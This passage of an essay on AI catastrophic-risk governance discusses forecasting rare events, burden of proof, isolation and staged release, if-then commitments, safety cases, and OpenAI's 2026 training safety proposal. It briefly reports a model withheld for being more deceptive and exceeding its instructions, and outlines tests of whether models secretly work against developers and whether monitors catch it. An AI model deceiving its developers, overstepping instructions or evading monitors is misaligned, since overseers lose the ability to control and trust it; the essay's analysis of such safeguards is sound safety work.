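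Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record is little evidence of skill at predicting very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that, under a standard scoring rule, each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better.

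That calculation assumes that the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough, because their scores would differ only on the rare events. Looking only at rare events requires even fewer forecasts. By the rule of three, if a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, her estimates are probably too high. Overestimates of rare events are therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But nobody can collect 300 independent cases that resemble extinction by AI, so the lack of past cases is their stronger objection.

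The criticism also applies to some arguments against benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, so anyone who allows for that chance has to guess it. The 1% chance of an invalid test in the earlier calculations was a guess of this kind.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends numerical estimates as a way to make beliefs clear. In one of its examples, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, but would raise the extinction estimate to one in 1,000 after such an attack. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-1,000 risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. The inconsistency supports the reply's argument, since nobody could have found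 it if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible."

The reply also describes how the site's forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. Newspapers were publishing confident and contradictory predictions at the time. This is only one success, for a familiar kind of event, but it shows how a changing forecast can summarise new evidence even when nobody knows the true odds.

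Low estimates of extinction risk from AI are no more reliable than high ones. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that projecting from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this would describe current systems rather than the future ones that worry people.

Much of the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so they put the burden on anyone calling for restrictions. Taleb and colleagues put it on whoever creates the risk. Both positions are reasonable, and no further forecast would decide between them. But neither justifies confident claims about what is unknown. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase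 the risk of extinction. In a comment on their site, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objected that people who cannot estimate the risk cannot be confident that restrictions would increase it.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander adds that such policies should also work if the risk is high.

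### Deciding without an estimate of the tail

Someone who trusts neither benchmark scores nor extinction probabilities can still often learn useful facts about a system, such as which computers it can reach, how much money it can spend and whether anyone can switch it off. If two ways of using the system are equally useful and one caps the possible loss at a lower level, that one is the better choice whatever the probabilities are.

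This reasoning supports limits on exposure. Taleb and colleagues favour barriers that stop damage from spreading, and they generally prefer removing a source of danger to adding a new defence, which may have its own faults. For an AI agent, this would mean cutting its internet connection before adding another AI model to watch it. OpenAI now does both. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training the company's most advanced models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation that other models repeatedly try to break. OpenAI adds monitoring because the Hugging Face incident showed that isolation can fail.

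Releasing a system in stages limits how many people are exposed to a fault before it is found. If a fault seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 10,000 users will cause about one such injury, while an immediate release to ten million would cause about 1,000. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond its instructions, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI did not need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe to make that decision.

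Like gradual adoption, stages work less well for very rare faults and for faults that appear only when huge numbers of agents interact. They also depend on being able to reverse a step. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall a weapon that someone has already built with the model's help.

Another approach is to agree on conditions beforehand. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises by developers to have specific safeguards in place if a model has a particular dangerous ability, and to delay the model if necessary. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that consumers could not easily get that guidance. People who disagree about whether such a model will arrive soon can still agree on what its developer should do.

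These commitments depend on a test that recognises the dangerous ability, though not on an estimate of the probability of disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, warns that a test may miss the ability and leave a model with inadequate safeguards. She also criticises companies' policies for not rigorously justifying their numerical thresholds, and notes that several models together might cause a catastrophe that none would cause alone. A test result that indicates danger is easier to rely on than one that indicates safety, as with forecasts of rare failures.

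A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Each claim needs its own support, so a reader can see which claims depend on a test score and which on a physical barrier. If a conclusion requires five independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%, which a single overall rating would hide.

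In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star." Bu reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that a colleague outside the training team would write a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk separately. The training team would have to respond, and each senior reviewer could veto the run. If staff did not acknowledge an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The company would also have a plan for pausing all affected runs as soon as a new finding, such as a security vulnerability, might invalidate the safety case.

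The dissent and the pauses are a sensible response to the problem Ord and colleagues described, that an argument may contain a flaw its writers have not noticed. But as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, the proposal covers only this kind of training, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. Mowshowitz thinks the plan would be a great improvement, but that even if fully carried out it would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries in particular that it relies on listing risks, and that the list could leave out the one that matters.

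In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to carry out assessments that complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz describes the plans in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo Research will examine four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers:

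1. Training did not reward such behaviour.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

A failure of the fourth claim would also undermine the third, because a record with no attempts is reassuring only if monitors would have noticed an attempt. It would weaken the second as well if the tests relied on the same monitors. The evidence about training could still hold, because the assessors can inspect the training data and records directly.
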